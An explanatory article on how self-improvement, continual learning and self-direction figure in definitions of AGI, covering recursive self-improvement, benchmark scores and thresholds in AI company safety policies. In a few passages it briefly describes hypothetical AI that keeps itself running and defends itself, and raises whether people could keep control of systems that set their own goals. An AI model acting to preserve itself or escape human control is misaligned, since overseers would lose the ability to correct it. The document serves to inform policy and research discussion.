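# Self-improvement, self-learning and self-direction in definitions of AGI, and their strategic significance

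## What it means for an AI system to improve, teach or direct itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most definitions are based on how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Some researchers also ask whether the system can improve itself, learn new skills without help, or choose its own tasks.

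Writers often conflate these abilities. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used "recursive self-improvement" for models that learn as they go. Its examples were Google DeepMind's interest in models that keep learning after their training ends and OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These projects are different, since a model could keep learning about its users for years without doing any AI research, and an automated researcher could design better models without remembering its earlier work.

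### How a model is made

Today's general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, divides the making of a model into stages. First, developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming,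 a computer can often check the answer, and the reward can be based on the result. Finally, developers add ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and they release the system.

A model's weights normally stop changing once it is released. The model can use what a user tells it for as long as that text stays in its context window, but this doesn't change the weights. Developers do update models, either by training them a little more or by connecting them to databases of recent facts. Engineers decide when to do this and what data to use.

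Better models come from researchers' work, computing power ("compute") and data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, roughly estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", though each factor is quite uncertain. AI systems doing research could most directly affect the efficiency of algorithms, since its growth largely reflects research. AI systems can also produce training data and help design chips, but somebody still has to build the chip factories.

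Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* divides the researchers' share of the work into engineering (writing the code, running the machines and overseeing training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, reading the results and choosing the next idea).

### Three capabilities in one coding assistant

Suppose a company uses an AI coding assistant. On Monday the assistant spends an hour on a bug and finds that the payment server rejects dates written in the American order.

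**Self-learning** means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills from experience, without engineers retraining the system. If an assistant works out how to fix a fault on Monday and fixes the same fault at once on Tuesday, it has learned something. The hard part is keeping what was learned, which researchers call continual learning. Almost any current assistant would use the fix for the rest of Monday's session, because the text is still part of its input. Writing notes to a file and rereading them on Tuesday comes closer to self-learning, though people disagree about how close. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that looking things up in a store of documents is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning needs.

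**Self-direction** means choosing one's own tasks, subgoals or goals instead of receiving them from people. Anthropic illustrates its degrees with an engineer's career. A newcomer is told that the export button is broken and fixes it. Someone more experienced is told that the network slows under load and works out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A coding assistant that notices it is weak at database queries and sets itself exercises in them has chosen a subgoal, but the company behind it chose the larger aim of good code. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys many working systems of this limited kind, including R-Zero, in which a "Challenger" makes up problems and a "Solver" learns to answer them, with training alternating between the two.

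**Self-improvement** means making changes that leave the system, or its successor, more capable. The assistant might rewrite the tool it uses to search the company's code, or the company that built it might use it to help train the next model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, adds that a change is always an improvement according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests, a human rater or another model. If the assistant rewrites its search tool but has no way of telling whether the searches got better, it may well have made itself worse.

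Each capability can exist without the others. The assistant that remembers the date format knows one more fact about one server, but that fact doesn't make it better at programming in general or improve its successor, and it still needs someone to assign it the next bug.

An assistant could also start every morning with the same fixed weights and no notes, under the instruction to work on whatever the code most needs. It would direct itself to a fair degree, but it might well pick the same problem every morning because it would retain nothing from the day before.

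One test that Anthropic runs on each new Claude model comes close to isolating self-improvement from self-learning and self-direction. The company gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Similar speedups to real training code would make a successor cheaper to build. The model doesn't need to remember any of the work afterwards, and people set the goal and the measure of success.

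Self-improvement, self-learning and self-direction overlap. An AI assistant that learns a lesson as general as "read the error log before editing anything" gets better at its whole job, so some self-learning is also self-improvement. A system that keeps improving itself for a long time will also need some self-direction, because it has to choose what to try next, even if people still control its final goal.

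### What can be changed

Self-improvement covers changes of very different weight, from a corrected sentence to a new model. They form a rough ladder.

| What changes | In the coding assistant | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | It rereads its draft fix and corrects a mistake | Until the task ends |
| Stored notes | It writes down the date format for next time | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
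| The scaffold | It rewrites its search tool or its standing instructions | Across all later tasks |
| The weights | It trains further on its own successful fixes | Usually as long as that version stays in use |
| The training method | It finds a better way of turning fixes into training | In every model trained that way |
| A whole successor | It designs and trains a new model | From the next generation on |

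Self-improvement is easiest to overstate at the bottom of the ladder. An agent that corrects and saves a file has improved the file, but Liu and colleagues count the agent itself as improved only if the change reaches something it will use again, such as its weights or tools. Chen and colleagues order methods by how long their effects last, and their order does not quite match the table's. In what they call test-time training, a system adjusts its weights while in use, and the adjustment may last only for a session, whereas changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

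A higher rung is not always more powerful, since a good new tool may help the assistant more than a poor round of training. The rungs differ more reliably in cost and in how easily people can check them. An engineer can read a note or a rewritten script in minutes, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights that way. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

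Data can transfer an improvement from one rung to another. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through code and designs, which they compare to genetic evolution, from improvement through reusable products of past effort, such as tools, proofs and worked solutions, which they compare to culture. Their remaining route is division of labour among many AI agents. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved by the cultural route, reaching superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games while its basic design stayed the same. Similarly, a coding assistant's notes from this year could become training data for next year's model.

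### When a loop becomes recursive

Self-improvement is recursive when each improved system is better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Liu and colleagues give a compact way to see what the word requires:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing being changed, k counts the versions, and Φ is the feedback, such as test results. I is the *improver*, the mechanism that proposes changes, tries them out and decides which to keep. Suppose X is the coding assistant and I is a script written by engineers that runs the assistant on a thousand bugs, keeps the fixes that work and trains the assistant on them. After ten rounds the assistant may be a much better programmer, but the script has not changed. The loop would be recursive only if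 the improver also got better along the way. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. At its second level a fixed updater changes the model or its scaffold, and at its third the updater itself is also revised.

Only some kinds of self-improvement are therefore recursive. Correcting an answer never is, because nothing carries over to the next round. A change to notes, scaffold or weights is recursive only if the changed part helps produce later improvements. If the assistant also maintains the script used to train it, better programming might produce a better script, which would produce better programming. But a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Training that helps it build web pages faster, for example, probably does little to help it design machine-learning experiments. A new training method directly changes how the system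 is improved. A successor becomes part of the loop only if someone uses it for AI research.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines the term less strictly. It requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system in later work and improvement. AI companies also differ, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some count any case of AI feeding back into model development, and others require full autonomy. Under the looser definition, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters, a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers use old models to write code for new ones. Under the strict one, Anthropic's own essay places it in the future. An announcement that recursive self-improvement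 has arrived is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

Recursion does not determine how fast a system improves either. Each round could make the system slightly better at improving itself, but progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding further improvements grew faster than the system's ability to find them.

### Whose self, and who decides

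The "self" in these terms is ambiguous, because an assistant that helps to train its successor does not itself change. The successor may have a different design, different weights and none of the assistant's notes. Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word in a "purely structural way", to mean that the process feeds back into itself, without implying anything about identity.

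The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. In the "easy" case, AI researchers replace human researchers and build other, better AI. In the "hard" case, a system rewrites its own design to become more efficient while keeping the same memories and goals. AI companies mostly describe a partial form of the easy case, in which a whole organisation often does the improving. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, recursive improvement can come from AI agents, people, automated tests and computers working together, without any single program rewriting itself. The easy case seems to be enough for rapid progress. The distinction matters more for human control, because the easy case doesn't guarantee that a successor will have its predecessor's goals.

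The word also doesn't make clear how much people still do. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates each improvement. A person may review every change, audit the results of an automatic test, or not be involved. Nearly all the work in their survey falls in the second group. Their scheme takes the objective as given, as they acknowledge, so a system with no human reviewer could still be pursuing a target that people chose. Letting the system choose its own target is a separate step towards autonomy from removing the reviewer.

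### Breadth at one moment and change over time

Breadth of knowledge and skill is different from the ability to improve, teach or direct oneself. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57 per cent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, based on what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. Both methods produce a profile of a system's abilities at the time of the test.

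Self-improvement, self-learning and self-direction describe how a system's profile changes and who decides on the changes. Two coding assistants could have the same profile on Monday, but by Friday one might have moved ahead because it remembered its mistakes, practised what it was bad at or rebuilt its tools, while the other was unchanged. These capabilities do not depend on breadth, since AlphaZero taught itself three board games and could do nothing else.

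The contrast is imperfect, because the capacity to learn is itself something a system has or lacks on the day of the test. Burnell and colleagues include learning among their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can store new information from recent experience, and GPT-5 scored zero out of ten. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on this ability would have a form of "amnesia". Their score does not include the ability to build a successor. They call a system that can carry out all AI research and development without human input "Recursive AI", and they think it could arrive before or after AGI. Autonomy has been equally hard to classify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework grades autonomy separately from performance and generality.

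Some researchers hold that a system which cannot learn or act on its own initiative is not generally intelligent, however well it scores on tests. Others would define AGI by breadth of ability alone and track self-improvement as a separate milestone. A more consequential dispute is whether AI systems that do AI research would bring years of progress in months or would soon run short of chips, experiments and easy ideas. People also interpret the present evidence differently, because AI systems already do much of the work at some companies, but it is hard to tell how much this speeds up the models' improvement. They disagree, too, about whether the first company or state to automate its AI research could turn a lead of some months into lasting power over its rivals, and whether people could keep control of systems that set their own goals.

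## The view that learning and autonomy belong in the definition of AGI

Suppose a company trains a model on every kind of office work that exists in 2026, and the model does all of it as well as a skilled employee. The next year brings a new tax law, a new accounting program and a new type of contract. A good employee would be slow for a few weeks and then adapt. If the model can't learn on the job, it wouldn't improve until its developer retrained it. People who want learning in the definition of AGI would say that this model has many skills, but that its generality is limited to what it was trained on.

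*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the ability to learn new skills essential to generality because nobody can list every future task in advance. A larger store of skills wouldn't solve this problem. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that a very large collection of narrow skills could nearly satisfy a definition made from a list of tasks and still lack what the definition was meant to capture. Definitions based on learning instead use a system's ability to learn a task as the criterion, even if it can't yet do the task.

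The word "general" can mean that a system can be trained for any task or that it can perform many predefined tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction in its list of eight notions of generality that researchers use. Public claims about AGI rarely make clear which meaning the speaker intends. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

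### Definitions since 1955

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence", listed machine self-improvement among its aims, alongside language, abstraction and problem-solving, according to the compilation *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival the human brain and can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", but AI researchers didn't notice the term.

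The term AGI spread through a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 the book had the working title "Real AI", and that Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* credits this wording to Goertzel and Legg, but Goertzel wrote it with Pennachin, and Legg contributed the name.

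Other parts of the book went further. In the chapter *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) required a system that acquires knowledge and skills autonomously and "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". This combines self-learning, self-direction and self-improvement. The opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, described a program that "controls itself autonomously" and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. These researchers were describing the artificial mind they hoped to build, and the editors admitted that general intelligence was not fully well defined. Their wording is good evidence of the field's original ambition, but it doesn't settle where the threshold for AGI should lie today.

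Later definitions included only some of these requirements. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Murray Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity* (2015) describes AGI as AI that has no built-in speciality and can learn to do "as broad a range of tasks as a human". His description doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", with no reference to learning.

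A fixed model could meet OpenAI's definition if it did most paid work better than people and without supervision, though it would need retraining as the work changed. Critics have mostly objected to measuring AGI by economic value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to money, and Morris and colleagues doubt that it captures abilities such as emotional intelligence. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out the word "autonomous" when he described AGI as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields".

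Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, puts the most weight on learning. Xu takes it as an axiom that a system which cannot learn is not intelligent, and calls intelligence a "meta-capability" that produces skills at particular problems. Xu defines an AGI as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies certain further principles, which Xu leaves for other researchers to debate. In an open environment, conditions may change so much that old regularities stop holding. The limit on resources matters because a system with finite memory has to choose sensibly what to forget. Xu builds on the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The review *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds the same emphasis on adaptation and learning across otherwise different traditions.

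Xu argues mainly from the history of AI. Programs have repeatedly solved problems that seemed to need intelligence, and people have later decided that the programmers did the thinking. That objection is much weaker if the system worked out the solution itself. Xu concludes that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence only while it trains.

That consequence may not follow. Xu defines adaptation as performance that tends to improve, together with internal changes in certain directions. A chatbot that learns a user's odd file format over an afternoon arguably meets both conditions through the text in its context window, although its weights stay fixed. Similarly, some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories of new events, yet they can follow a conversation and reason about it, and few of us would call them unintelligent. Xu doesn't specify how long a system must retain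 what it learns, and the definition needs to.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of reasoning tests, gave the idea a mathematical form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in words that *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* reproduces. Simplified, the measure is:

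intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system performs, weighted by the value of the task. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs greatly from anything in the practice material, so a system gets almost no credit for reciting memorised answers. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had before practice. Experience is the relevant information it took in during practice.

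Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, both with skill at 1, generalisation difficulty at 0.6 and priors at 0.1. The first needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the second needs 1.1 units and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent, even though both play equally well. If a programmer had written a winning strategy into a third program, it would need no practice, but its large priors would lower its score.

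Chollet discounts priors and experience because enough hand-written rules or training examples will produce strong play at almost any fixed game, and the result then reflects the developer's effort more than the system's ability to handle something new. This is the store-of-skills argument again, except that Chollet regards general intelligence as a spectrum, so his formula sets no threshold for AGI.

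The formula is also hard to apply. Chollet defines its terms using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would solve a task, and no general method exists for finding those programs. Nobody can say precisely how much relevant knowledge a model already has after training on much of the public internet. Researchers therefore rely on tests designed to limit how much prior knowledge helps. In ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation that Chollet co-founded, a system enters unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules.

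AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. These results make it hard to argue that current models can't learn anything unfamiliar. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that heavy publicity turns ARC into another score for companies to chase. The test also measures only learning within a task. Chollet's formula has the same limitation if the system is examined straight after practice, because a system that forgot the card game by the next week could score as well as one that remembered it for years.

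### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should cover both generality and performance. It should include cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks, but not require physical ones. It should depend on a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It should use tasks that resemble those people value in real life. Finally, it should define stages, as the levels for self-driving cars do, and not only an endpoint.

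The resulting grid has two columns for generality, narrow and general, and a row for each level of performance. The examples below are from the original 2023 version, in which the general column had none above the first level.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
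| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd notes that the 2025 update of their paper still placed current systems at the Emerging level, although Todd rates them as expert at coding tasks that take several hours and superhuman at recalling information. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from this uneven performance across tasks.

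The definition includes learning new skills among its metacognitive tasks, along with knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. Morris and colleagues call such abilities "key prerequisites" for generality. But a system reaches a level by performing well enough on *most* cognitive tasks, and they leave open whether any tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, are always required. A model that could do everything except learn might therefore meet the paper's scoring threshold without satisfying its principles.

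Xu objects that the framework pays too little attention to how systems acquire their abilities, and that its logic would favour building a separate solution for each problem and joining them together. This seems unfair to the framework's principles, which do require learning. But it is a reasonable criticism of the scoring, which does not clearly prevent a developer from doing what Xu describes.

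A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. A hospital could own an AGI and only let it give second opinions. This restriction would not make the system less capable, which is a good reason to leave permission to act out of the definition.

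A better argument for including some autonomy comes from learning itself. A learner that studies only what others assign will have trouble discovering what it is missing. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes AGI as an artificial scientist that can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments. Such a system needs autonomy and motives, and it has to balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has.

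But a scientist who picks the next experiment may still be working on a question someone else chose. The argument supports requiring a system to choose its own subgoals, but gives little support to stronger demands. Andrew Smart's 2015 definition of strong AI, for example, requires a system "in no way controlled or influenced by human operators". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a more modest standard in 2024 with his "powerful AI", which takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and works "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. An examiner can test a system against this standard without giving it any control over its final goals.

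### A zero in the ten-domain test

Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that draws on a century of statistical work on mental tests. Memory storage means keeping new information, and memory retrieval means recalling stored knowledge fluently and without making things up. The scores below are out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
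|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The storage questions involve ordinary tasks. An examiner might ask for a summary of yesterday's novel draft, or for a balance sheet in the format discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on "adaptation", which is worth one point within reasoning and tests whether a system can infer a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Its rapid improvement over GPT-4 therefore came almost entirely from greater knowledge and better reasoning and perception. Autonomy hardly features in the test, apart from one point for planning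 towards a given goal.

These figures are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official result for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year of their 2025 paper and named continual learning as one of the barriers.

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate their total score as an ordinary average of ten domain scores, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in memory storage gets a total of 90 per cent. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the same system would get zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. They recognise the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

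Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10 ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages them. Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58 per cent, which falls to 24 by this method, while GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

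Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from zero to 16 per cent, and would raise that of the system with nine perfect scores and no memory from zero to 25 per cent. Fourati's combined measure is more stable. For the system without memory, it would be about 38 with the replacement and about 36 without it.

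The measure rises sharply when a system improves in an area where it had scored zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its score on Fourati's formula would rise from 24 to roughly 55. A small improvement in memory might be worth that much in practice, but the formula is not evidence that it is, because the score would jump by a similar amount if the zero had been in auditory processing.

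Fourati compares the combined measure with two outside tests. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning test in the ARC series, GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to its 24 on the combined measure than to its average of 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test, GPT-4 scored roughly 6 per cent, close to its combined score of 7 and far below its average of 27. Percentages from different tests can easily be close by chance, so these matches support the measure only weakly. The better argument is that human abilities depend on one another, and that someone who remembers nothing from yesterday will struggle with almost any long project. That argument is about memory in particular, and a minimum requirement for memory would express it more clearly than the choice of mean does.

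### Whether notes and long inputs count as learning

The first of the six principles in *Levels of AGI* is that a definition should test capabilities, not processes. This suggests an objection to giving GPT-5 a zero for memory, because if the principle is right, it shouldn't matter how a system remembers. An assistant that looks up a client's name in a file still gives the right name. With a context window large enough for months of correspondence, or a tool for searching the company's records, it may be able to do everything an employee does with memory.

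Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval from a database helps with facts, but it can hide the fact that the model has no memory that changes with experience. They suggest that something such as a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights during use might work better.

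This reply combines two claims. The first is that the workarounds fail on long tasks. This is a claim about capability, and the objector should accept it if it is true. The second is that retrieval cannot replace the "holistic, integrated memory" of real learning. By itself, this is a claim about mechanism, which is irrelevant to a definition based on capabilities. People also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and we do not consider them less capable for it. The ARC-AGI-3 results also partly favour the objector, because Astra's score rose by more than 37 points when the surrounding software let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next.

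Even so, a test of short tasks can't show what happens over weeks, and some lessons are hard to keep in a file. A model can easily write down the date format that a server accepts, but a beginner who reads an experienced negotiator's notes before every meeting will still negotiate like a beginner. If models are like people in this respect, notes will work well for facts and less well for skills. Models may differ, since they can read and apply far more text than people can, and experiments on continual learning would have to test this.

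The objector is therefore right about how to test a system, but learning still belongs in the definition, because learning a new job is itself a capability. An examiner could give a system an unfamiliar job for a month, allow it any notes and tools it likes, and compare its work in the first and fourth weeks. If it improved about as much as a capable new employee would, at a reasonable cost, it should get credit for learning even if its weights never changed.

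## The view that self-improvement is a threshold separate from AGI

A capable adult can learn most jobs, given time, but very few adults could build a better AI model than the leading companies have. Matching people across a wide range of tasks and automating AI research are therefore different achievements, and an AI system might manage either one first. A system could write training code, design experiments and interpret the results better than anyone at an AI company, yet fail a broad test of human abilities because it can't follow a film or recognise a tune. Another system might pass that test while knowing almost nothing about machine learning, like most educated adults.

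People who want a separate threshold think automated AI research is more urgent to plan for than AGI, because it could produce other dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. A government that promised to act "when AGI arrives" might wait a year because systems were still poor at recognising tunes, even though AI research was already running at several times its old speed. It might also take emergency measures over a system that matched an educated adult but had no effect on the pace of research.

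### Seven kinds of advanced AI

Hendrycks and colleagues close *A Definition of AGI* with a list of seven kinds of AI, only one of which is AGI.

| Kind of AI | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Keep itself running indefinitely, obtain resources and defend itself |
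| AGI | Match or exceed a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all of AI research and development without human input, producing more advanced systems |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses its economic value |

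Some of the other six could come before AGI or after it, since the list isn't a sequence. A Pandemic AI might know little outside biology, so it could come before AGI. Replacement AI could come after, because it has to be cheap as well as capable, and "almost all tasks" presumably includes physical work, which the test for AGI leaves out.

The gap between AGI and Recursive AI follows from what the AGI test covers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They test abilities that educated people commonly have and leave out specialised know-how with economic value. Machine-learning research is that kind of know-how, so a perfect AGI score wouldn't show that a system could do it. Conversely, a system could lose all ten points for hearing and still design an excellent training run.

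Hendrycks and colleagues provide a long battery of questions to test for AGI, but they define each of the other kinds of AI in only a sentence. An outsider would have trouble using the definition of Recursive AI to decide whether it had arrived, especially if people at the company developing it still approved occasional experiments.

### Why the choice of definition matters for policy

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family of related concepts and list eight of them. Four compare a system's performance with people's, requiring it to do most economically valuable work at human level or above, carry out most professions as well as a typical person, match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, or meet the ten-ability standard of Hendrycks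 and colleagues. Three describe a system that can pursue complex goals without being told how, one that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, and one that can carry out original science from hypothesis to experiment. The last, "transformative AI", is defined by effects on the world as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

The RAND list includes recursive self-improvement as one definition of AGI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a separate name. This disagreement is mostly about labels. Sarma and colleagues themselves use "AGI" mainly for human-level general capability, and they think planners need to know which concept a forecast is about.

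One reason to separate the concepts is that they may be realized at different times. A system could do most paid work without pursuing goals independently in the way that worries safety researchers, and a system that falls well short of every definition of AGI could still be dangerous in hacking or biology. Another reason is that a capability can exist inside a company long before the public can use it. This matters more for self-improvement than for most capabilities. An AI accountant has little effect on the economy until firms adopt it, but an AI system that does AI research can change its developer's next model while the developer is still its only user. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond when a capability first appears, while policies on jobs and education can follow its economic effects.

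Small differences in wording also produce very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Both dates look far too late now, but a planner who took either one as "the forecast for AGI" would miss how much the answer depends on the wording.

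The same problem came up in the 2024 "Day After AGI" exercises, which RAND described in a 2025 report. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations "varied dramatically" depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected to have. Because both varied, this result can't show how much the definition alone mattered. The two factors may be hard to separate anyway, since someone who thinks of AGI as automated AI research will probably expect less warning before the next advance.

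Sarma and colleagues propose triggers that planners can use without settling the definition of AGI. For example, if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise their plans. They also consider the speed-up of AI research to be the most relevant indicator of rapid gains in capability. AI companies are best placed to measure this speed-up, but a company may not want to publish its figure if its rivals keep theirs secret.

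### Thresholds in company safety policies

Three leading developers have written a version of this threshold into their safety policies, and none of them makes it depend on AGI.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses systems for this ability only in AI research. It considers this field easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

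Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated AI research. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI's aggregate capabilities, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

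An AI that doubled what each researcher got done would probably fall well short of doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3, for a gain of 9. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

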